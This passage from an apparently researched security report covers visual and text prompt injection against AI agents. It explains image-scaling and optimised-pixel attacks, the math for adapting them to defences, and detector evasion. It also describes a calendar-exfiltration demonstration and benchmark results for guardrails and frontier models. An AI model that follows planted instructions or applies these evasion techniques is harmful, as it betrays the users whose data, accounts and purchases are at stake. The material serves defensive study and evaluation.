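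Small models that developers can run themselves are still easy to fool, especially when the pop-up looks ordinary. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used common online notices, such as an expired session, a check that the visitor is human or an offer of price alerts. The button led to a page or download belonging to the attacker, but its address appeared in the page's code and not in the screenshot. Without defences, an agent running Qwen3-VL-8B completed the harmful action in 92.0% of runs when it worked from screenshots alone and in 89.3% when it ran as a browser agent.

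A notice such as "Sign in again to continue" falls somewhere between a command and a deception, because it gives an instruction that real websites display every day. Several of the defences the researchers tested reduced the success rate of VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which state the harmful task openly, to nearly zero. Most of the defences hardly affected the ordinary-looking notices. The study covers only three fairly small models, so it doesn't show how a leading model would respond.

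*MIRAGE* (2026) generated altered screens for ten phone apps, tested five agents, and found all of them vulnerable. How realistic a screen looked did not predict whether the attack would succeed, so a filter that rejects crude or badly placed images would be unreliable.

### Picture puzzles

An image can carry instructions without containing any words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* demonstrates commands in the form of a rebus, a puzzle in which pictures represent words. For example, a printer, a waving person and a globe led a model to write a program that prints "Hello, world". Other sequences of icons led models to read or delete a file.

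Text recognition finds nothing here because the picture contains no letters, but the model can still solve the puzzle. NVIDIA notes that developers now train models to reason about images and solve visual puzzles, so this weakness comes partly from an ability they want. A person could see the icons too, but might easily take them for decoration.

NVIDIA's examples show that such a command can work, but the company gives no success rates and reports no trial in which an agent came across a puzzle on a web page while doing another task. The relevance of a pop-up or email mattered a lot in the other tests, so an agent shopping for soft drinks might well ignore a row of unrelated icons.

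NVIDIA therefore recommends checking what the model produces, particularly before it runs code or opens files. If a puzzle leads to a command that deletes a file, a filter can inspect the text of that command. Checking the output does not help with the Diet Pepsi picture, because the resulting action is an ordinary selection.

### Ratings, warnings and confirmation

Ratings weakened the effect of the false badges on the Diet Pepsi page, but agents do not use such information consistently. Wang and colleagues planted a review meant to make the agent cancel a purchase. They gave the review either a bad rating that matched its complaints or a good rating that contradicted them. With GPT-5, the attack's success rate was 55.56% with the bad rating and 19.44% with the good one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 86.11% with either rating.

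An attacker who writes a review also chooses its rating, so they can easily make the two agree. A product's average rating is better evidence against a seller's own picture because it comes from buyers, but sellers can arrange fake reviews, and a new product has no ratings. A shop could publish its real bestseller list as page data so that an agent could check any bestseller badge in a picture against it.

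Warning the model has not worked well. In the 2024 pop-up tests, Yanzhe Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to ignore pop-ups, and the screenshot agent's click rate rose from 93.3% to 95.9%. They suspect that the agents could not tell pop-ups from the rest of the screen. A more specific warning, which also told the agent to ignore on-screen instructions to click, lowered the rate to 52.0%. However, an agent given this warning may also ignore instructions it needs, such as those on a form.

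In VPI-Bench, a warning had no significant overall effect on the attack success rate, lowering it for some combinations of model and website and raising it for others. Haichuan Zhang and colleagues tried three published warnings on their screenshot agent, and the attack succeeded in 96.5% to 98.7% of runs, slightly more than without a warning. Showing the model four worked examples of cautious behaviour reduced the rate to 36.9%, but it rose to 69.8% when the attackers had up to ten attempts to revise each pop-up.

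Training seems to matter more than anything a developer writes in the prompt. Saban attacked Sonnet 4.6 with planted page content under four system prompts, one of which told the model to follow any notices on the page. The attack failed in all 24 runs. None of these studies tested whether such training also makes a model less influenced by a bestseller badge.

Another option is to ask a person to confirm each purchase, and NVIDIA recommends explicit confirmation for sensitive actions generally. No study here measured how often people would catch a manipulated purchase this way. The closest evidence comes from a text attack in which Wang and colleagues edited the user's request so that it no longer gave the agent permission to complete purchases. The attack's success rate fell only from 77.78% to 65.97%. Leaving out permission is therefore too weak, and the agent program or the shop has to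 block the checkout until somebody approves it.

Asking the user to confirm an action should work best when the action is clearly unrelated to the task, such as downloading a file while shopping. An automatic version of this check compared every action with the user's request before allowing it. It reduced the success rate of the ordinary-looking pop-ups against the browser agent from 89.3% to 70.4%, but also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. Asking the user about every alarm would soon cause approval fatigue.

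With the altered Diet Pepsi picture, the agent would ask the user to approve a 15-pack of the drink they had requested, and the user would have little reason to refuse. In DECEPTICON, people resisted social proof much better than agents did, but they were browsing the pages themselves and could compare the options. A confirmation prompt would give the user a similar chance to compare if it also listed the packs the agent rejected, with their prices and ratings.

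## Images whose instructions people cannot see

People could see the false badges in the altered Diet Pepsi picture, but an image can also look ordinary to a person while a vision-language model reads an instruction in it or mistakes it for something else. Attackers can do this by exploiting the way many systems shrink an image before passing it to the model. They can also make small pixel changes, calculated to make the model produce a particular output.

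### How shrinking can reveal an instruction

When a system shrinks an image, it calculates each pixel of the small picture from pixels of the large one. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies one pixel and ignores those around it. Shrinking a picture from 2,000 by 2,000 pixels to 500 by 500 this way keeps 250,000 of the original 4 million pixels, or 1 in 16. The model receives only those pixels, so an attacker can change them to form a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. A person who sees the picture at full size may notice only slight graininess.

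Other methods take a weighted average. Each colour value in the small picture is then

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are the values of nearby pixels in the large picture and the weights add up to 1. Nearest neighbour gives one pixel a weight of 1 and the rest 0. Area averaging gives all 16 pixels in the example a weight of 1/16. Changing one of them from black to white, a difference of 255 levels, then changes the result by only about 16 levels. The attacker has to alter much more of the picture, which makes the change easier to notice. Bicubic interpolation, another common method, also uses 16 pixels but gives some of them far more weight than others, so an attacker can concentrate on those.

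An image that shrinks more, such as a large photograph, leaves more room to hide instructions. A 1920 by 1080 screenshot shrunk to fit Claude's standard resolution limit would keep about 58% of its pixels under nearest-neighbour scaling, so an attacker would have to alter more than half the picture to control the whole result.

Xiao and colleagues described image-scaling attacks in 2019, and Quiring and colleagues analysed their cause and proposed defences in 2020. The early attacks mostly aimed to make an image classifier give the wrong label. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that the idea was not new when Trail of Bits applied it to current AI products in August 2025. By then, the shrunken picture could contain a written instruction, and the model reading it might have access to tools.

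### Products tested and the calendar theft

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reports successful attacks on Gemini CLI, Gemini's website and API, Google's developer platform Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark. Software libraries implement the same shrinking method differently, so the researchers first had to send test patterns to each product to learn how it shrank images.

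The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI connected to Zapier, a service that lets an agent operate other applications. The user uploaded an image that looked harmless. The shrunken version contained an instruction to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker, and the agent followed it. Zapier's default configuration for this connection approved every tool call automatically, so the agent sent the email without asking the user for approval.

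Gemini CLI had no image preview. Vertex AI Studio displayed the image at full size, which could make users wrongly believe they had checked what the model would receive. Trail of Bits reports no response from Google or Genspark and gives no success rates, so its tests show that the attack works on these products but not how reliably.

Trail of Bits prefers that products limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a product has to shrink them, it should show the user the version that the model receives, even in command-line tools. An attentive user would have noticed the calendar attack in such a preview. Previews help much less when an agent takes its own screenshots or fetches images from the web, because nobody checks each one. Trail of Bits therefore considers it more important to require the user's confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive tool call.

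### How much shrinking the attack needs

Attackers can also refine an image by trial and error. *Chameleon* (2025) describes a program that adjusts an image based on the target model's responses. Its attacks succeeded in 84.5% of attempts across several degrees of shrinking, compared with 32.1% for images prepared without this feedback.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, measured how the effect depends on the size the image is shrunk to. They generated 300 images of 512 by 512 pixels, with letter shapes worked into busy textures such as foliage and woven cloth, and tested them on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model. They counted an attack as successful if the model reported the hidden instruction after the image was shrunk but not at full size.

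| Size after shrinking | Reduction in each direction | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 pixels | 8 times | 58.75% |
| 128 by 128 pixels | 4 times | 17.68% |
| 224 by 224 pixels | 2.3 times | 6.85% |
| 336 by 336 pixels | 1.5 times | 5.60% |

An eightfold reduction is extreme, since a widescreen image would have to be about 11,600 pixels wide to shrink that much before reaching a Claude model with the standard resolution limit. Images tailored to one product's shrinking method, like those in the Trail of Bits tests, may work with a smaller reduction. Zhao and colleagues also tested only what models could read at full size, and they do not claim that people would miss the letters.

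The agents usually did not act on the hidden instructions they read. When the researchers placed the images on web pages, an agent running Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 67.67% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.00%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30.33% and 3.67%. With images from a baseline method, the agents took such actions in 2.33% and 1.67% of cases respectively, so the increases over the baseline could be due to chance.

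### Faint text in screenshots

A cruder method is to write the instruction in a colour that people can hardly distinguish from the background. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, used faint light blue text on yellow to attack Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. When a user took a screenshot of the page and asked a question about it, the assistant read the hidden text as a command and could act on it with its browser tools. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They reported the flaw on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October, without giving a success rate. They suspect that Comet used text recognition but could not confirm this because its code is not public. If it did, a text guardrail could have checked the extracted words before they reached the model.

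### Optimised pixel changes

The second main method does not need any letters. The attacker chooses an output, such as a tool call, and searches for a small change to the image that makes the model produce it. In symbols, the attacker looks for the change d that solves

maximise P(y | q, r(x + d)), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here x is the original image, r is the resizing step, q is the text the model receives with the image, and y is the target output. P is the probability that the model produces y. ε limits the change dᵢ to each colour value, so that the altered image still looks like the original. An attacker who controls only part of the screen must also keep d at zero everywhere else.

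For an output of several tokens, P is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so exact control is difficult. If each token in a 33-token command has a 99% chance of being correct, the whole command has about a 72% chance. At 90% per token, the chance falls to about 3%. Anything that slightly weakens the effect of the pixel changes can therefore make the attack fail.

The search normally requires access to the model's weights, which security researchers call white-box access. With the weights, a program can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each colour value would affect P. The program moves all the values slightly in the direction that raises P, cuts back any that exceed the bound, and repeats this many times. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the providers of closed models don't release theirs.

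### Malicious image patches

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) applied this method to agents that control a Windows computer. They placed an altered patch in a desktop wallpaper or in a social media post's picture, where it covered about a seventh of the screenshot. The agent combined a Llama 3.2 vision model with a screen parser, a program that finds and numbers the buttons and other elements on the screen.

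Each patch encoded a short program that either filled the computer's memory with junk or opened a pornographic website. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's output matched the program exactly. Patches optimised for one request and one screenshot often worked with other requests but never with other screenshots. The researchers then optimised each patch over 12 requests and 12 screenshots at once. The table shows the range of success rates for these patches across the tested settings and programs. The first column of figures applies when the model always picks the most likely token, and the second when it samples tokens according to their probabilities.

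| Test condition | Most likely token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and screenshots used to make the patch | 100% | 90–93% |
| New requests and new screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
| New requests and screenshots, different screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| New screenshots, reached after the agent had taken several steps | 42–67% | 38–45% |

An attacker doesn't need to know the user's request or the exact layout of the screen, but success depends much more on which model the agent uses. One patch optimised for three Llama 3.2 models succeeded against them in at least 92% of attempts, but it failed on a fourth model from the same series.

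Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a one-in-a-million success rate could compromise hundreds of systems if agents became as popular as chatbots. They also suggest that a hijacked agent could repost the image and spread it like a worm, though neither of the two programs they tested did this. In the multi-step test, they inserted the patch directly into the screenshots, so it did not have to survive the compression that a social media site may apply to uploads.

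A patch can also work without an unusual command. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, altered a single picture on a page, such as a product photo or a tutor's portrait, to make an agent choose that item. Earlier attacks of this kind often targeted a fixed output such as "click item 3", which fails if the page reorders its items and the attacker's picture gets a different number. Han and colleagues optimised their pictures over many arrangements of the page and updated the target number each time.

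The tests covered six open-weight models and 2,250 tasks in which the agent normally chose an item other than the attacker's. With the altered picture, the browser clicked the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for the strongest earlier attack. In one set of tests run to the end of the task, the agent completed the purchase, booking or selection in 86.9% of cases. The success rate was lower on home-service sites, where the pictures were often smaller.

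The 91.9% figure comes from page layouts that the researchers had also used to make the pictures, so it may overstate success on new layouts. On public websites, they swapped the picture inside their own browser instead of uploading it, so it skipped any resizing and compression the shop would apply to a real seller's picture.

### Transfer to closed models

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can optimise the image on other models and hope that it also works on the target. Later work shows that such pixel attacks are practical against commercial agents for some goals, although Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had considered them impractical in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* because attackers lack white-box access.

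The newer attacks usually aim to change what a model takes an image to mean, rather than to force an exact output. The attacker alters a picture so that several open image encoders give it vectors similar to those of a different picture. A closed model may use another encoder, but the altered picture will mislead it too if that encoder represents images in a similar way.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on five commercial models in August 2026. On average, the models' descriptions of the altered picture were close to the attacker's chosen picture in 66.7% of cases. The rate was 55.7% to 61.4% for three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

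A different attack by Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, had an average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models. On six of those models, halving the permitted change to the pixels lowered the average from 81.4% to 47.7%. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably protect it. The attack fooled GPT-5.5 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with high reasoning effort.

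In both studies, a language model compared the descriptions, and moderate similarity counted as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that when the descriptions had to match almost completely, its attack succeeded in only 3.3% to 15.0% of cases, depending on the closed model. The two later attacks might do better by that stricter standard, but the gap in success rates suggests that changing a picture's general subject is much easier than controlling its details.

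An altered image can do harm even if it only makes a model misidentify what the image shows. Nie and colleagues altered violent, sexual and other unsafe images and asked models to classify them. GPT-5.5's average detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. A provider that screens images with a vision-language model therefore can't assume that the model is immune to such attacks. A shopping agent might similarly mistake one product for another, although neither study tested agents making purchases.

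These attacks are most practical against agents that run open-weight models, because an attacker can optimise an image directly to trigger a chosen action. Misleading a closed model about what a picture shows is now practical too, but there is much less evidence that pixel changes can make one issue a particular command.

### Compression, resizing and screenshots

An altered image often goes through several changes before a model receives it. A website may compress it, a browser may display it at another size, and the agent's software may shrink the screenshot. Such changes can remove small differences between pixels.

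Attacks on a picture's general meaning survive image cleaning fairly well. Jia and colleagues tested six cleaning methods on 100 image pairs and six commercial models. The attack succeeded in 85.5% of cases without cleaning and 80.3% after JPEG compression. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered the rate to 60.5%. The most effective method, a network trained to remove adversarial changes, lowered it only to 58.7%. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) also gives examples of altered pictures that worked through the ordinary web interfaces of GPT, Gemini and Claude, including a panda that all three described as a dog. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds.

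Attacks that need precise control are more fragile. *MissClick* (2026) describes pixel changes that make a model click on a chosen part of the screen. After JPEG compression, the clicks hit the target only about 4% of the time. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes an attack on agents that control a computer. Compression and blurring also sharply reduced its success rate, but the rate under JPEG compression rose from 22.6% to 41.3% when the optimisation included compression. Tests that apply compression only after the image is finished can therefore overstate how well a defence works.

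### Defences against an attacker who expects them

Fixed resizing offers little protection against an attacker who knows the method. Aichberger and colleagues and Han and colleagues built the agent's resizing step into their optimisation. For scaling attacks, knowing the method helps the attacker choose which pixels to change. Replacing nearest neighbour with area averaging makes scaling attacks harder to hide, but it doesn't help against letter shapes large enough to survive averaging. In a defence test by Zhao and colleagues, this change lowered the attack success rate only from 68% to 67%. Refusing oversized images and not shrinking the rest prevents scaling attacks even if the attacker knows the rule, but it has no effect on optimised pixel changes.

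Zhao and colleagues also built a detector called ScaleGuard, which compares the full-size image with nine shrunken versions and rejects it if text appears consistently only in the small ones. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 harmless images. The researchers then gave an attacker access to the detector and one round of retraining. The detector caught 27.5% of the new images, down from 40.0%, but the new images worked less often even without a defence, and 15.0% succeeded against the detector. This is promising, but it rests on 40 attack images, and a persistent attacker would retrain more than once. ScaleGuard also has to examine every image ten times.

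Random transformation means that the system crops, blurs, compresses or otherwise changes each image in a way the attacker can't predict. The attacker can respond by optimising for the average over many possible changes:

maximise E[P(y | q, t(x + d))],

where t is a randomly chosen transformation and E is the average over all of them. The resulting image doesn't have to work perfectly under any single transformation, only well enough under most. Jia and colleagues used a related idea when they optimised their images under varying brightness and colour. Without this step, their success rate on commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. A defender can use stronger transformations, but these also make small text and buttons harder for the agent to read.

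In adversarial training, developers add altered images to the training data and teach the model to respond to them correctly. This can make it harder to find alterations that fool the model. An attacker who has the new weights can still repeat the search on the retrained model. Aichberger and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained model, but they note that new attacks keep exposing weaknesses in models that researchers had considered robust.

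Han and colleagues found that existing defences for agents had little effect on their attack. Defences designed specifically against it lowered its success only when they also made the agent considerably worse at ordinary tasks. For now, Aichberger and colleagues recommend either not using agents that control a computer or running them in a virtual machine that contains no sensitive data.

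## What text guardrails miss across the cases, and which defences cover it

A text guardrail would have received the attacker's instructions in some of the eight cases and could have blocked them. In others, it would have received only ordinary text or nothing. The table compares the main attacks in each case.

| Case | Attacker's position | What changed | What a text guardrail would receive | What would have stopped the attack |
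|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's shell variables | Author of a page or document the agent reads | The variable naming the program that Git starts | The planted text, then "git branch" | A new shell with fixed variables for each command |
| Files that outside programs run | Author of a page or project file | Hook settings, Git configuration, a Python interpreter or a task file | Planted text in most demonstrations, then an edit to a project file | Running the editor and its helpers inside the sandbox |
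| Hosted sandboxes | Supplier of a spreadsheet or package (Amazon); publisher of a kit (Docker) | DNS lookups that carried data; the address that received a key | The text in the spreadsheet; a placeholder instead of the key | DNS servers that refuse unlisted names; approval tied to one exact destination |
| LiteLLM's March releases | Holder of a stolen publishing token | An installed package | Normal prompts and responses | Waiting a few days before installing; a short list of outgoing destinations |
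| Third-party routers | Router operator | The tool call, or nothing if the router only copied secrets | The original call at the provider; the altered call on the developer's machine | Signed responses for altered calls; a direct connection for both attacks |
| OpenClaw and LiteLLM flaws | Owner of a web page; user with a valid login | The address that received a credential | Nothing (OpenClaw); an ordinary prompt (LiteLLM) | Sending each credential to one fixed address only |
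| Visible false claims | Seller on a shopping site | A product picture | Unchanged page text, then an ordinary selection | No reliable control, though real sales figures would expose a false badge |
| Hidden image instructions | Supplier of an image | Pixel values | The message sent with the image | Not shrinking uploads, for scaling attacks; no complete defence against optimised pixels |

The controls in the last column do not need to recognise malicious wording. Text guardrails fail in these cases for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

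### Three reasons for failure

Text guardrails check only the text that goes into or out of the model, so they may miss altered pixels in an image, a changed shell variable or malware on a router's host. To detect these, a defender has to inspect the image, the shell or the host itself.

The guardrail may also check the text too early. If a provider checks a tool call before sending it to a router, the router can still replace the command afterwards. Running the same filter on the developer's machine helps because it would check the altered command, but a signature detects the change more reliably.

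Finally, the text may be harmless on its face, like "git branch" in the Cursor attack. For a filter that receives only the text of such a command,

P(block | attack) = P(block | normal use).

A filter that stops the command in 30% of attacks also stops it in 30% of ordinary uses because the text is the same in both, and more training examples cannot change that. The word "bestseller" in a product listing poses the same problem.

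One attack can involve more than one of these failures. When a router swaps a package name, the provider's filter has already run, and a filter on the developer's machine receives an install command that looks normal.

### WAInjectBench: attacks and detectors

Filters also miss malicious text that they receive in time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, tested detectors on samples from six published attacks against web agents, which are agents that operate websites:

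- VWA-Adv slightly alters a product photo so that a captioning model, which describes images in words for the agent, writes a misleading caption. Some of these captions contain an instruction.
- EIA adds a nearly transparent element to a page to make the agent enter the user's personal data there.
- Pop-up uses the pop-ups from the 2024 study of agents that click on them.
- VPI uses the pop-ups, emails and messages from VPI-Bench.
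- WASP puts instructions in Reddit posts and in issues on GitLab, a site for software projects.
- WebInject changes a page's pixels in ways optimised against the agent's model.

The researchers collected 991 malicious texts and 2,707 harmless ones of the same kinds, such as comments, emails and captions. Two annotators agreed that 601 of the malicious texts contained an explicit instruction. The image collection has 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images, mostly screenshots.

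Five of the detectors read text. PromptArmor asks GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction. Known-answer detection gives a model a secret string and tells it to repeat the string while ignoring the text. If the model fails, it has probably followed an instruction in the text. DataSentinel trains this method against a simulated attacker that learns to evade it. PromptGuard is a small classifier from Meta, and Embedding-T is a simple classifier that works on vectors representing the text.

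Another five detectors read images. Two ask a model directly, one using GPT-4o and the other the smaller open model LLaVA. A third uses a version of LLaVA trained for the task. JailGuard makes several altered copies of an image and checks whether a model describes them inconsistently. Embedding-I is the image equivalent of Embedding-T. The researchers also combined the detectors of each kind, counting an alarm from any one as a detection. In the main test, none of the detectors had been trained on attacks against web agents.

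| Detector | Input | Malicious samples detected | False alarms on harmless samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | Text | 27.6% | 0.1% |
| DataSentinel | Text | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| PromptGuard | Text | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| Known-answer detection | Text | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Embedding-T | Text | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All text detectors combined | Text | 30.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | Image | 38.1% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA, trained for the task | Image | 20.8% | 9.3% |
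| JailGuard | Image | 6.8% | 4.5% |
| Embedding-I | Image | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA | Image | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All image detectors combined | Image | 49.8% | 13.8% |

These averages depend heavily on the mix of samples. PromptArmor detected none of the texts that lack an explicit instruction, which make up 39% of the malicious collection, and about 46% of the texts that contain one. The results for the best detector of each kind vary even more between attacks.

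| Attack | PromptArmor, reading text | GPT-4o, reading screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| VPI | 95.6% of page text; 54.8% of emails and messages | 93.8% |
| EIA | 91.9% with an instruction; 0.0% without | 77.6% with an instruction |
| WASP | 60.7% | 92.9% |
| VWA-Adv | 40.4% of captions with an instruction; 0.0% without | 0.0% |
| Pop-up | 0.9% | 75.5% |
| WebInject | No text sample | 0.0% |

A false alarm rate that looks low for one text can still be high for a whole page. The combined text detectors wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issues. A page in that collection has about 6.7 of them on average, so if false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one on a page is

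1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 ≈ 15.5%.

An agent that visited ten such pages would have about an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. PromptArmor alone, with a false-alarm rate of 0.25% on this type of text, would flag under 2% of pages.

Changing the alarm threshold would not fix the weaker detectors. Those with an adjustable threshold ranked a random malicious sample above a random harmless one with a probability between 0.52 and 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. Training a detector on one attack helped it detect that attack but often no others. After training on WASP, Embedding-T detected 90% of new WASP samples and none from the other attacks.

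### Reading the screenshot or reading its words

The pop-up results show how much a detector's input can matter. PromptArmor and the best image detector both use GPT-4o, but PromptArmor found 0.9% of the pop-ups and the image detector found 75.5%. All 216 pop-up texts contained an explicit instruction. Liu, Wang and colleagues think the surrounding text obscured this instruction, while the screenshot showed an obvious change to the page.

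The usual plan of extracting the words from an image and passing them to a text filter looks unpromising, because all five text detectors together found only 1.4% of the pop-up texts. Perfect text recognition would not improve the filter that reads the result. The comparison is not exact, because the attack also adds text to the page's code that does not appear on the screen. A filter that received only the visible words might do somewhat better.

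Image detectors did well when the attack visibly changed the page but poorly when it changed pixels imperceptibly. All five together caught only 12.8% of WebInject screenshots. The benchmark also gives no separate false alarm rate for harmless pages with pop-ups, such as cookie notices, so GPT-4o's rate of 0.3% on ordinary screenshots may understate false alarms in everyday browsing.

Better image detectors will probably appear, and ScaleGuard, which detects scaling attacks, is an early example. But a detector that looks for instructions would miss the Diet Pepsi picture because the picture contains none.

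### Frontier models in browser and computer use

The model may resist an injection that every filter has missed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports several tests of this. One uses a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers as a successor to its public attack competition. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and other tool use, and 1,130 attacks that worked on several models.

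Anthropic also tested coding and computer use with Gray Swan's Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its results. Some tests added probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser result comes from The Decoder's account of the system card, and the February figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

| Setting | Model | Conditions | Attack success |
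|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed agent tasks | Opus 5 | Fixed attacks, no added safeguards | 0.2% on one attempt; 2.0% within 15 |
| Mixed agent tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fixed attacks, public service with any safeguards it has | 3.1% on one attempt; 20.0% within 15 |
| Coding | Opus 5, with extended thinking | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each; attacker trained on earlier models | 0.56% of attempts, in 13 scenarios; with probes, 0.18% in 4 |
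| Computer use | Opus 4.6, with extended thinking | Up to 200 attempts | 17.8% on one attempt; 78.6% within 200; with safeguards, 57.1% within 200 |
| Computer use | Opus 5, with extended thinking | 14 scenarios; attacker optimised on the same scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, in 1 scenario; with probes, 0.25% in 1 |
| Browser use | Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Computer use became much more resistant to attack between February and July. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 equals 11 of 14 scenarios, which suggests that Anthropic used the same number of scenarios both times. By July, attackers succeeded in only one. The comparison is approximate because the attacker and the scenarios may have changed.

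The average success rate for attacks on Opus 5 in computer use hides a weak spot, because all the successful attacks occurred in one scenario, where about 7.6% of attempts succeeded. The probes roughly halved the overall rate when the model used extended thinking, but without it the rate rose slightly, from 0.39% to 0.43%. So few attacks succeeded that neither change is strong evidence about the probes' effect in computer use, though they clearly helped in the coding test.

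Even with no successes in 129 browser scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Anthropic describes browser agents as particularly exposed because any web page, advertisement or embedded document may contain an instruction, and the agent can take many different actions in response. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

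Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that the model matched or improved on Fable 5 in every type of environment. In those tests, as in normal use, the older Opus 4.8 could answer in place of Fable 5.1 when one of Anthropic's blocking classifiers intervened. Opus 4.8 was much easier to attack in the coding test, where 7.03% of attempts succeeded against it with extended thinking, so a system's resistance can depend on which model handles the request.

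Anthropic gave its adaptive attackers more attempts and more knowledge of the target than most real attackers would have. But the tests measure whether a model follows planted instructions, so they don't cover a router that changes the model's output or a seller whose false badge contains no instruction.

### How much a better text filter could prevent

Several attacks on execution environments started with planted text, including the Cursor attack, most of the sandbox demonstrations and the spreadsheet attack in Amazon's sandbox. If a text guardrail removes that text, the agent never changes the variable or writes the file.

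However, in two of these three cases, an attacker can also get in without needing the model to follow an instruction. A project can contain a hostile hook file from the start, and a compromised package can run code in a hosted sandbox.

A better filter could also catch some of the image attacks, such as a pop-up that openly states a harmful task, or the sentence in a shrunken picture if text recognition runs on the version the model receives. It would miss the false badge and pixel changes that form no words.

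Text filters could stop much less in the three gateway cases. LiteLLM's malware and the OpenClaw link worked without any text from the model, and the LiteLLM key theft used a connection setting in an otherwise ordinary request. A filter on the developer's machine could stop some rewritten tool calls but could not prevent secrets from being copied. Overall, a perfect filter for planted instructions would stop the Cursor attack, parts of four other cases and almost nothing in the gateway cases.

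Real filters also miss many attacks when the attacker adapts. When Liu, Wang and colleagues rewrote the WASP texts by hand to remove explicit instructions but keep the attacker's intent, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70.2% to 35.7%. The 70.2% differs from the 60.7% in their main results, but the drop is large from either figure. They did not optimise the new texts against the detector, so a persistent attacker could probably lower the rate further. They also did not check whether agents still obeyed the rewritten texts, which may be less persuasive than the originals.

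Simple word filters are even easier to evade. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* notes that attackers can switch languages, alter word boundaries or use unusual characters while keeping the meaning. It recommends converting text to a standard form first, then combining a filter based on meaning with controls on the agent's actions.

Software can also write injections. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted two methods to agents that use email, banking, travel and team-chat tools. GCG surrounds the attacker's request with gibberish tokens chosen using the target model's gradients. In TAP, a language model writes several injections, receives the agent's responses and revises the most promising injections.

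The researchers tested 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts and GCG in 24.1%. TAP's injections are probably also harder for a filter to spot, because they are fluent text that can resemble an administrator's order.

TAP succeeded in about 5% of attempts against GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues also report a 30% success rate when each attack gets four attempts. Four attempts averaging 5% can reach at most 20%, so the two figures must have different bases. Injections optimised on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker needs access to the target model or a similar one. But one injection could work across many user tasks, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask.

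Text filters are therefore useful against attacks that begin with text, as the probes in Anthropic's coding test show. They reduce how often these attacks get through but do not limit what an attack can do once it has.

### Limits enforced outside the model

Bhattarai and Vu propose treating the model as an untrusted source of suggestions. The model chooses an action from a fixed list and fills in typed fields, such as a recipient and an amount. A checker that contains no language model then calculates

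σ(action, parameters, context) = allow or deny,

where the context includes the user's identity and the session's permissions. Another program converts permitted actions into real tool calls. If every action passes through the checker and the checker works correctly, no output from the model can cause an action that is missing from the list or that σ denies. This holds however persuasive the planted text is, which no learned filter can guarantee.

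Bhattarai and Vu also track data with labels such as untrusted, internal and confidential. Before data moves, the checker compares its label with the destination's, so the agent cannot post a confidential file to a public website through a channel the checker controls. The third part of their design separates the component that reads untrusted content from the one that can act.

An attacker may split a forbidden action into several permitted ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, address this by checking the state that an action would produce. If s is the current state, a the proposed action, δ(s, a) the predicted next state and Φ the set of safety rules, the system carries out a only if

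δ(s, a) ⊨ Φ,

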